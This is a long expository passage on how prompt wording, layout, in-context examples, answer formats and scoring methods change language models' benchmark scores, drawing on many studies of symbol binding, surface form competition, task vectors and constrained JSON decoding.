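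Webson and Pavlick took such results as evidence that models do not use instructions as people do, but they had assumed how people would behave. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption and found it partly wrong. When the prompt put an irrelevant remark about Middle English between the two sentences, people still judged entailment and scored 79%, while four models scored between 67% and 83%. Entailment seems to be a natural guess for both people and models when the prompt gives no usable instruction.

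People and most of the models responded differently to misleading instructions. The researchers chose sentence pairs for which judging shared words and judging entailment gave opposite answers. In one item, the first sentence was that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe, and the instruction was to judge whether "A female rabbit is called a buck" had many words in common with it. It does, but the first sentence does not entail it. People generally followed the instruction, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to judge entailment instead. GPT-4 was closer to people, although its results varied widely from prompt to prompt.

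### What examples in a prompt supply

Many tests put worked examples before the question, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". This helps, and the obvious explanation is that the model learns from the examples which reviews count as positive. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested that explanation by replacing the labels with random ones, so that a glowing review was as likely to be labelled "negative" as "positive".

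The experiments covered six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Scores were generally much higher with correctly labeled examples than with no examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

Random labels cannot teach a model which reviews are positive, so the models must have been able to tell positive reviews from negative ones before they saw these examples. The prompt without examples had not revealed this ability. Min and colleagues also conclude that accuracy without examples can underestimate what a model is able to do.

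Further changes to the examples showed that they had given the models information about what kind of text to expect, which answers were available, and the need to follow each text with an answer. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the comparisons. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. Listing texts without labels, or labels without texts, was no better overall than giving no examples.

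These are averages, and labels mattered more in some cases. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases when its labels were random, and nearly 10 points across classification tasks when every label was wrong. The study also covered only tasks with a fixed set of answers.

Together with Webson and Pavlick's results, these suggest that models of the period often recognised a familiar task from the general look of a prompt and then did that task, regardless of the instruction or the labels. This habit raises scores when the examiner wants the familiar task and lowers them when the examiner wants something unusual. In The Gradient's *What Do LLMs Know About Linguistics?*, Terra Blevins describes a test in which GPT-NeoX had to label words by part of speech after examples that consistently used the wrong names, as if every noun were called a verb.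 Its score fell sharply, often because it gave a word its usual name, which was correct for the ordinary task but counted as an error in the test. The score fell much less when the examples used numbers instead of names.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

If examples only help a model recognise a task, they should be useless for a task it has never met. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two abilities by changing the labels in three ways, shown here with invented reviews:

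| Labels in the examples | "A delight" | "I left halfway" | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | Recognition and learning |
| Random | negative | negative | Recognition only |
| Abstract, with no description of the task | 1 | 0 | Learning the mapping from the examples |

In the abstract condition, the researchers drew a new assignment of numbers to categories for every test question, so a model could not rely on an association between, say, 0 and "negative". It had to work out from the pairs what the numbers stood for.

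Across 16 datasets and three families of models, scores with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as prompts included more examples. Even GPT-3's smallest version, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples. Scores with abstract labels started lower but rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 32 examples, the largest models scored well above their results with random labels. Correct labels also mattered more as models grew, which limits Min and colleagues' finding.

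Pan and colleagues admit that the two abilities may not be fully separate. A model that works out that 1 means "positive" still relies on an idea of positive reviews that it acquired in training, so its success could be an advanced form of recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, nevertheless found signs that the abilities are distinct. The two competed during training, and models tended to use examples less well when the competition was stronger.

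### The task vector

Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can continue with "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that models compress such examples into something close to a single internal state, which they call a task vector.

1. Give the model the examples followed by an unrelated query, "Plum →".
2. Stop partway through the network's layers and copy the list of numbers that represents the final arrow. This is the task vector. It cannot contain anything about corn, because corn has not appeared.
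3. Start again with only "Corn →" and no examples.
4. At the same layer, overwrite the arrow's numbers with the copied ones.
5. Let the remaining layers run and read the answer.

They tried this on 18 simple tasks, including translating a word and naming a country's capital, with seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the transplanted vector, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. Without examples or a vector, their accuracy was 10% to 20%.

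In another test, Hendel and colleagues left one task's examples in the prompt but inserted the vector of a different task. With examples of giving the next letter of the alphabet and a vector for capitalising, the model largely followed the vector and disregarded the examples, capitalising correctly 77% of the time.

The contrast between steps 3 and 5 is useful for interpreting a wrong answer. "France →" on its own doesn't specify the task, which could be to give a capital, a language or a translation. The weights are the same with and without the vector, and the vector comes from a prompt about other countries, so the link between France and Paris must already be in the model.

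The tasks were all simple and had one-token answers. Hendel and colleagues also did not explain how a network builds or uses the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples, but describes the mechanism as still poorly understood.

### Changes of layout

If a model identifies its task partly from how a prompt looks, then layout changes that wouldn't matter to a person could affect its score. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured this on 53 tasks in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They kept the instruction's meaning and the examples the same and varied only the formatting, such as capital letters, spacing, colons and whether options had letters or Roman numerals. For each task, they calculated the difference in score between the best and worst layouts,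 which they call the spread.

With ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. In one task, sorting passages into four types of stereotype, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so ignorance alone can't explain the 4.3%, and something in the original layout must have pushed the model towards wrong labels.

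Layout also affected larger models and instruction-tuned ones. Over 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, so which of two models scored higher could depend on the layout used to compare them. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least two in a different layout.

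The spread is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst layouts, so it tends to grow as researchers try more layouts. It also depends on the scoring. When a reply had to begin with the exact answer, 24% of single changes to the layout, such as a different separator, moved accuracy by five points or more. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the valid answers, the figure was 11%.

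In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that the scoring method accounts for much of the sensitivity in such studies. They gave seven models 12 differently worded and formatted prompts on six tests, and scored the replies both by conventional rules and by having another language model judge whether each reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the conventional method compared the probabilities of the answer options, and Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation to half a point. It also made the ranking of four open models more stable, raising the average rank correlation between prompts from 0.30 to 0.92.

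On a mathematics test, the conventional scorer accepted equivalent expressions and was about as stable as the judge. This supports Hua and colleagues, because it shows that a tolerant rule can serve the same purpose as a judge. The result for Gemma-2 also shows that comparing the probabilities of answer options does not remove the effects of the prompt.

### How much sensitivity remains

With suitable scoring, a model's average score is now fairly steady across prompts. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues found a standard deviation of between 0.4 and 2 points for every model. But they also had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 prompts, and individual results were less steady. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, correctness changed with the prompt, and on a difficult science test the figure was 48%.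 The average can stay steady because the questions a model newly gets right under a new prompt offset those it newly gets wrong.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measured these changes directly on more than twenty models, among them GPT-5.4-Mini. They reworded the questions themselves, typically seven to ten ways, and human annotators agreed with at least 96.9% of a sample of the automatic decisions about whether a rewording kept the meaning. For the median model, the share of questions that it answered correctly in some wordings and wrongly in others was:

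| Test | Share of questions that depended on wording |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 55% |
| MMLU (multiple choice, many subjects) | 37% |
| GSM8K, MATH-500 (mathematics) and BFCL (using software tools) | 20–24% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 6% |

Suppose a model answers a question correctly for a fraction A of the question's possible wordings. With k wordings chosen at random, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ, and the chance that all k are correct is Aᵏ. If A is 0.6, five wordings give a 99% chance of at least one correct answer and an 8% chance that all five are correct. These two measures can rank models in opposite orders. GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B had nearly the same average on BFCL, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead when a model had to succeed on all five wordings and 6.8 points behind when one success was enough.

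A correct answer in one of several wordings is good evidence of knowledge only when the answer is hard to guess. A model that guessed independently among four options would be right at least once in eight wordings 90% of the time, so some of MMLU's 37% may be luck. The answers in SimpleQA are names and dates that are hard to guess, and its share was only 6%. The models failed to answer most of its questions correctly in any wording, which suggests that rewording a question rarely recovers an obscure fact.

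*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger figures for eight open models. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K as published, but only 38.2% when it had to solve all of the roughly 20 rewordings of a problem to get credit for it. If each rewording independently caused the model to fail one in 20 of the problems it had originally solved, it would still solve only 36% of them in all 20 rewordings. The low score is therefore compatible with each rewording having only a small effect.

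Some of the rewordings may also have changed the problem. Breaking a problem into smaller questions eliminated 48.9% of correct answers, compared with 11.7% for adding whitespace. In the example of such a rewording that Thakur and colleagues print, the visible text contains questions about four books but not their thicknesses. Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information, which was correct if the full version also left out the thicknesses. Another language model checked the rewordings, but no person did.

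Stronger models seem to answer simple questions more consistently. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that Qwen3, Gemini-2.5-pro and o4-mini gave the same yes-or-no answer almost every time a question was rephrased, while Llama-3.1's answers were sometimes split nearly evenly between yes and no. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how often those models change their answers.

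### Why a changed prompt changes the score

When a model's score changes after a harmless edit to the prompt, the model may have misread the task or reached its answer by a different route, or the score might have varied even without the edit.

When a model answers the wrong task, its errors form a pattern, because its replies are correct for a different question. Webson and colleagues could detect this pattern because they had chosen items on which the intended task and the one the model answered had opposite answers. An examiner can also state the task more fully or add examples, and see whether the errors disappear.

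When a model's route changes, it still understands the task but recalls or calculates the answer differently. Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode, which makes it generate intermediate text, changes the route without changing the questions. Faghih and colleagues found that this lowered average accuracy on MMLU by only 3 points, but the model succeeded on more wordings of 25% of the questions and on fewer wordings of 32%.

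When a model fails a reworded problem, someone often has to read its reply, because the score alone can't show whether the model misread the task or the wording affected its calculation. Thakur and colleagues describe a problem about the price of apples and oranges that Qwen3-8B solved in ordinary English but failed when it was written as variables and a formula ending "What is total_cost?" If the model wrote a program instead of giving the total, it misread the task. If it tried to calculate the total and made a mistake, the wording affected its calculation.

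Noise is the easiest cause to check, because it only requires running the same prompt again. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, two identical runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 42% when p is 0.7. One changed answer after one edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit had an effect. Faghih and colleagues compared the effects of wording and noise by asking four models each question in seven wordings, five times per wording. Answers differed more often between wordings than between repeated runs in 11 of 12 comparisons. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% between repeated runs. Even when the software always took the most probable token, repeated runs differed on 0.2% to 4.9% of questions.

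Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise, and averaging over wordings reduces the effect of any one wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that neither helps with a choice that stays fixed throughout, such as the scoring method, whose effect researchers can see only by changing it. When attempts are limited, trying new wordings is also a better way to find out what a model can do than repeating one wording. In Faghih and colleagues' comparison, trying five wordings once each produced at least one correct answer more often than trying one wording five times, by 1.1 to 9.7 points.

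## Turning an answer into a letter or a yes or no

A model can understand a multiple-choice question and know the answer, but still get the question wrong when it has to turn that answer into a letter. How likely this is depends on how the experimenter collects the answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a question from a common-sense test: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle, and only the whirlpool bath makes sense.

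### Ways to score one question

Experimenters usually tested early language models on such questions without showing them the options. They gave the model the question and computed how probable each option was as the next piece of text. If x is the question and yᵢ is option i, the model's choice is the option with the highest value of

P(yᵢ | x)

To correct for length, many experimenters compare the average log probability per token instead. For an option made of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ, this is

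(1/n) × [log P(t₁ | x) + log P(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing by the probability that the option has without the question:

P(yᵢ | x) / P(yᵢ | d)

Here d is a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:". The ratio measures how much the question raises the option's probability, so an option doesn't score higher for being a common phrase.

The most common method today is to list the options in the prompt, label them A to D, and compare the probabilities of the four letters as the next token:

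P(A | x, options), P(B | x, options), P(C | x, options), P(D | x, options)

Or the experimenter can let the model write a reply, and have a person or a program work out which option it names.

Even the three formulas for option text can disagree, as these invented numbers show:

| Option | Tokens | Probability after the question | Average per token | Probability after the lead-in | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
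| Coffee cup | 2 | 0.0009 | **0.030** | 0.0003 | 3 |
| Whirlpool bath | 3 | 0.00001 | 0.022 | 0.0000001 | **100** |
| Cup | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 2 |
| Puddle | 1 | **0.004** | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 40 |

The average here is the geometric mean, which ranks options in the same order as the average log probability. The same model's answer to the same question is the puddle, the coffee cup or the whirlpool bath, depending on the formula.

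### How synonyms split probability

"Whirlpool bath" is an unusual phrase, so it has a low probability. A model that understands the question may still put most of its probability on "bathtub" or "a bathtub", which are good answers but not on the list. Probabilities add up to 1, so every good answer outside the list takes probability away from the one on it. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In their example, GPT-3 has to name the most populous nation in North America. It gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "Canada" the higher one when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A.", even though its knowledge of population is the same in both cases.

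They compared the formulas on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. These are some of the scores for the largest GPT-3, in per cent:

| Test | Lead-in only | Option text | Average per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

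A 2.7-billion-parameter version scored 42.8% on OpenBookQA with the ratio but 17.2% with plain option text, which is worse than guessing among four options. Someone who saw only the lower score would have concluded that the model knew no science.

The ratio did not always help, and the lead-in column suggests why. It shows how often the model rated the right option most probable without seeing the question. On OpenBookQA this happened much less often than chance, so the wrong options tended to have more common wording, and dividing that out helped. On HellaSwag it happened much more often than chance, so the division removed useful information.

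Synonyms can't always change the result. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition as the total probability that goes to synonyms of the options:

Σ [P(Gᵢ | x) − P(yᵢ | x)]

Here Gᵢ is the set of all strings that mean the same as option i, including the option itself. If the total probability of strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options, synonyms cannot change the choice. Suppose the top two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, and strings outside the list have 0.10 in total. Even if all of those strings were synonyms of the second option, its total would be only 0.35. In the whirlpool example, the four options together have less than 1% of the probability, so synonyms could easily change the choice.

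### Linking an answer to its letter

Listing the options in the prompt avoids most of this competition, because the model only has to produce a letter. It also lets the model compare the options, and takes one run instead of one run per option. But the model now has to connect the option it favours with the right label. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call this ability symbol binding. In one of their examples, GPT-3 answered "A" when A was pizza, and again when they reversed the order and A was French beans.

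One way to measure symbol binding is to put the options in every possible order and record which option the model chooses each time. The score for a question is the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequent option. With four options there are 24 orders, and each option is in position A in six of them, so a model that always answers "A" scores 25%. A model that always chooses the same option scores 100%, even if that option is wrong, because the score measures the ability to use letters rather than knowledge of the subject.

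On 100 science questions from OpenBookQA, GPT-2 and a smaller version of InstructGPT scored close to 25%. The two most consistent models were Codex and the largest InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further on computer code and on following instructions. GPT-3 itself was about half as consistent. Accuracy on the full set of 500 questions followed the same pattern:

| Model | Best of the three option-text scores | Letters |
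|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4% | 41.4% |
| InstructGPT | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 83.0% |

GPT-3 and InstructGPT look almost equally knowledgeable when judged by option text, but 36 points apart when judged by letters. However, judging by option text can also underestimate what a model knows, since InstructGPT gained 19 points from seeing the options together. Codex did better with letters on 16 of 20 tests.

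*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used a task that a model could not fail for lack of knowledge. The prompt gave the answer ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?") and listed four colours with letters. Every model tested could produce the word "yellow" when asked without letters, so a model that did not produce the right letter had failed to link the answer to its letter (symbol binding).

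One of the models tested was Olmo 7B, whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. It was close to chance on the colour task after 80,000 training steps and close to perfect after 100,000, when it still did badly on harder multiple-choice tests. Difficulty with the format could have explained low scores on those tests at 80,000 steps, but it was no longer a good explanation at 100,000.

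Most of the models in this study could do the colour task with ordinary letters, with numbers and with an unusual set of letters (Q, Z, R and X), and one of those chosen for closer study had only 1.5 billion parameters. Robinson and colleagues' results for GPT-3 therefore no longer describe current models. Symbol binding is now a basic skill that even small models usually have, and when a current model does badly on a multiple-choice test, the most likely reason is that the questions are too hard for it.

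### Where in the network the letter is chosen

Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for the layer that determines the letter. They ran the model on a question with the right answer at A, then on the same question with the right answer at B. They then repeated the first run, but replaced the internal state at the last token with the state from the second run, one layer at a time. If the model switched from A to B, that layer's state already contained the choice.

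In the instruction-tuned Olmo 7B, the switch came at layer 24 of 32. Most of the effect came from a single attention head, a component that brings information from earlier in the text to the current position. Later layers mainly increased the probability of the letter the model had already selected. The important layers were much the same for easy and hard tests but differed between models.

With the labels Q, Z, R and X, the model took longer. Its middle layers gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and it switched to the labels in the prompt only at layer 29. This suggests that it first chose a position in the list and then found the label for that position.

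In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found more direct evidence of those two stages in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes to predict each model's choice from its internal states at the line break after the last option and just before the answer. They then shuffled the labels but left the options in place, so that the first option might be labelled C. The probes at the line break could still identify the position of the option the model would choose but not its letter, while those just before the answer could identify only the letter.

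A model can therefore identify the right option but match it to the wrong letter. These experiments don't show how often this happens, because Wiegreffe and colleagues swapped states only between questions the model had answered correctly. Both studies also used only models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Preferences for certain letters and positions

Models also favour some answers for reasons unrelated to the question. Wong and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that models prefer particular labels, such as "A", and are sensitive to the order and length of the options and the choice of symbols. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that such preferences persisted after further training on multiple-choice questions, and attributed them mainly to weak symbol binding. The preferences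 became much weaker when the model was trained to learn each option's content along with its symbol.

A preference for one letter can lower a model's score even when the model favours the right option on content. Suppose there are two options and, based on content alone, a model would give the right one twice the probability of the wrong one. Suppose it also gives "A" three times the probability of "B", whatever the options are. If the right option is at A, the odds in its favour are 2 × 3 = 6 to 1, and the model chooses it. If the right option is at B, the odds are 2 to 3, and the model chooses the wrong one.

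One remedy is to ask the question in both orders and average the marks. A model that always gives the same letter then scores 50%, as it would on a long test with the right answers split evenly between A and B. Wiegreffe and colleagues averaged over all four answer positions, so such a model would score only 25%. Averaging stops a model from gaining marks because its preferred letter happens to be correct more often, but the preference still lowers its score.

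Another remedy is to combine the probabilities before choosing. In the example, multiplying the odds from the two orders gives 6 × 2/3 = 4, and the square root of 4 is 2, which is the model's preference on content alone. It now chooses the right option. More generally, suppose the log probability of option i in position j is

log P = sᵢ + bⱼ + c

where sᵢ depends on the option, bⱼ on the position and its letter, and c is the same for every option within a given order. If every option occupies every position once, the b terms add up to the same total for each option, and only the s terms can affect the choice. Four options need just four orders, each moving every option along by one place. Robinson and colleagues describe an earlier project that ran a model on each of these rotations and added up the probabilities, which has a similar effect.

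A preference for a letter cancels exactly only if it doesn't depend on what the option contains. Rotations also keep the options in the same circular order, so they cannot fully remove any effect of which option follows which. Combining probabilities still estimates what a model knows better than averaging marks does, because it recovers answers that a preference for a letter would otherwise hide.

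### Answering yes or no

The same question can be split into four yes-or-no questions, one asking whether a coffee cup would do, another whether a whirlpool bath would do, and so on. A model that leans towards "yes", as the davinci models did in the grammar tests, may say yes to all four. Shuffling the options can't correct this, because each question contains only one. The experimenter can cancel a constant preference by comparing the probability of "yes" across the four questions, but then the model no longer has to judge any option on its own.

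Judging whether a statement is true also seems hard for a model to learn. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model began to handle different kinds of question during training. It could complete a sentence with the right fact from about 70,000 steps and answer multiple-choice questions from about 99,000. A negated form of multiple choice took 868,000 steps, and judging whether a statement was true worked only in a later stage of training. A true-or-false test given in the middle of training would have missed facts that the model could already supply when completing a sentence.

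Preferences for a particular answer still cause errors in models from 2026. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. In one test, the models had to use a set of facts and rules to decide whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown. Every version, including the original models, correctly labelled only about 15% of the false conclusions.

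Kirouane and Petrocheilos also retrained one version with a different random seed, which changes only the order of the training data and some starting values. The share of true conclusions that it labelled "true" fell from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results for the other two kinds of conclusion did not change. They attribute the drop to the model shifting from "true" towards "unknown", not to a loss of reasoning ability.

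### The first token and the written answer

Comparing letter probabilities assumes the model would start its answer with a letter. A base model usually continues "Answer:" with one, but an instruction-tuned model may begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer. The most probable letter at the first token may therefore differ from the letter the model later gives.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two differ. They gave six instruction-tuned models the questions from MMLU and asked for a single letter. Each question appeared ten times with the options in different orders. A trained classifier read the written replies. These are the results for four of the models:

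| Model | First-token choice differs from written answer | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For the smallest Llama model, the two methods disagreed on about half of the questions, but their accuracy differed by only about 6 points. So in most of the disagreements, either both answers were wrong or the differences cancelled out, because each method was right on some questions that the other got wrong.

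On survey questions about public issues, where many models refused to answer, the disagreement reached 66.2%. Wang and colleagues also tried adding an example of the format that ended with "Answer: C". With this example, Llama 2 70B chose C about 85% of the time by the first-token method, compared with 32.1% when it was simply instructed to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. The example was meant to clarify the format, but it mostly biased the model's first token toward C.

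*Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also generally more stable than first-token choices when researchers altered the questions and options. The exception was Mistral, whose written answers and first-token choices mostly agreed and were about equally stable.

A written answer can also hide knowledge. Llama 2 7B refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, so it failed that part completely when the classifier was used on its replies, although its first-token choices earned some marks. Whether that should count as a failure depends on whether the test is meant to measure what the model knows or what it will tell a user.

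Accurate scoring also depends on reading the replies correctly. On a sample of the survey answers, a program that searched for fixed strings identified the chosen option only 55% of the time, compared with 99% for the trained classifier. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a similar problem with a scorer that took the last option mentioned in a reply. When a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer recorded one of those options as the answer. On one test this created a false difference of 29.8 points between two models, which disappeared once the scorer used the line that the prompt had asked for.

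The percentages for Llama 2 describe models from 2023, and the disagreement was already much smaller in the larger ones. The problem remains because many current models think before they answer, and a letter probability read at the first token of such a reply measures what the model would guess without thinking. For these models it is usually right to score the written answer, and a judge that reads replies carefully, such as the one Hua and colleagues used, removes much of the remaining instability.

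### Practice on the test format

Models learn to answer with letters during training, so one model can outscore another because its developers gave it more practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Training a model on the actual test questions spoils the test, but most researchers accept training on other questions of the same kind. In late 2023, developers began to report practices that may amount to training on the test task, such as adding instructions and question-and-answer text to base models' training data.

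Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, trained before or after November 2023. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on the mathematics test GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model further on the same practice problems, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and tested the models again. The difference between newer and older models fell to about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero.

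One might object that the practice taught the older models new facts as well as the format. For the multiple-choice tests, a comparison without any extra training answers this. The researchers scored two further tests by option text, as was usual for them, and then with letters. The sizes of the difference between newer and older models, in percentage points, were:

| Test | Option text | Letters | Letters, after equal practice |
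|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

On MMLU, scoring by option text reduced the difference to 0.8 points. The older models chose the right option text about as often as the newer ones and fell behind only when they had to answer with a letter. There is no such comparison for GSM8K, and practising on 600,000 problems could easily teach a model some mathematics, so the case that the older models already had the ability is weaker there.

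Before practice, every model in the Pythia family scored no better than chance on MMLU, which made it look as if the larger ones had learned nothing more than the smaller ones. After practice, their scores rose with training computation in much the same way as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Older models generally had begun to score above chance at about the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, but after 64,000 practice questions they did so at about the scale of the 410-million-parameter version. The ability that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models was therefore partly the ability to handle the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also report that practice moved the average model 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one model 16 places.

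Language models kept improving after 2023. The comparison holds training computation fixed, and newer models trained with more of it still did better. The models in the study are old, although its results extended to 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found something similar for models trained further to reason. They scored 27% better on average than their base models, but the advantage almost vanished once reinforcement learning at test time had made the base models equally familiar with the task. But some of the benefit of training on a stronger model's output remained.

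### A deficit that depended on the prompt

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the answer format affected scores when they checked whether their Greek training had damaged the models. On a test of common sense, all 12 trained versions they checked scored lower than the original models, by 3.0 points, which looked like the well-known problem of a model losing old abilities as it learns new ones. When they asked the same 300 questions with a prompt that allowed only a letter as the answer, the trained models scored 1.7 points higher than the originals. They withdrew the claim that the models had lost any common sense.

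They were right to withdraw it, but the second result is weak evidence of a real gain. On 300 questions, 1.7 points is about five answers, and changing only the random seed had moved the overall score of one of their models by 7.7 points. The agreement among 12 versions is also weaker evidence than 12 independent comparisons would be, because some versions share an original model. If that original happened to do well on these questions, all the versions made from it would look worse by comparison.

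The letter-only prompt also simplified the answer and stopped the models from reasoning at length before giving it, so the deficit may have come from badly formed answers or from reasoning in Greek that sometimes led a model away from an answer it would have given immediately. In either case, the models had the knowledge needed to choose the right option.

The letter-only prompt had the opposite effect on the logic test, where the original model's score fell to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. Working out whether a conclusion follows from several rules takes intermediate steps, and a model that may write only one letter has nowhere to write them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos concluded that experimenters have to choose the answer format separately for each ability they test. A single letter suited the common-sense test, where the model mostly has to recognise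 the sensible option, but on the logic test it would have hidden any reasoning ability the model had.

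## Answering in JSON or another required structure

When a model's answer goes to another program, a paragraph of prose is awkward to use, because the program needs labelled fields in a fixed arrangement. The most common arrangement is JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), which puts names and values in quotation marks inside braces. A reply to the tungsten question might have to look like this:

`{"reasoning": "W stands for wolfram, an older name.", "answer": "tungsten"}`

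A missing quotation mark, or a friendly sentence before the brace, can make the reply unreadable to the program. The structure might also make the answer itself worse, for instance if the model skips steps of a calculation to fit the fields. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define the cost as a difference:

Format tax = performance with a free-form answer − performance with the required structure

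If a model solves 80% of a set of problems in prose and 74% in JSON, requiring JSON lowers its accuracy by 6 percentage points. If its accuracy is higher in JSON, the structure helped.

### How constrained decoding works

A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt and hope that the model complies. Constrained decoding enforces the structure while the model writes:

1. The developer supplies a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted reply.
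2. The model computes its next-token distribution as usual.
3. Software sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.
5. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

In symbols, if v(x) is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the new probability of token x is

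p′(x | text so far) = p(x | text so far) × v(x) / Σ p(y | text so far) × v(y)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The method checks only the next token, which can distort the answer. Suppose a field must hold a whole number, and the model gives "3" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "4" a probability of 0.4. After "3" it would add a decimal point 90% of the time, because its most likely answer is 3.5. After "4" it would stop 90% of the time. The software allows "3" and then blocks the decimal point, so the reply is 3 in 60% of cases. But the model gave the complete answer "3" a probability of only 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, compared with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "4". Choosing between these complete answers in proportion to their probabilities would produce 4 in 86% of cases. Several research groups have developed decoders that reduce this distortion, assuming that it causes most of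 the format tax.

### The experiment that started the dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways for a model to answer. The model could answer in prose, answer in prose and then convert the reply to the required format, follow a prompt that specified the format, or use JSON mode, a setting that companies offer for getting valid JSON. The reasoning tasks were solving GSM8K's school mathematics problems, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects through a series of swaps.

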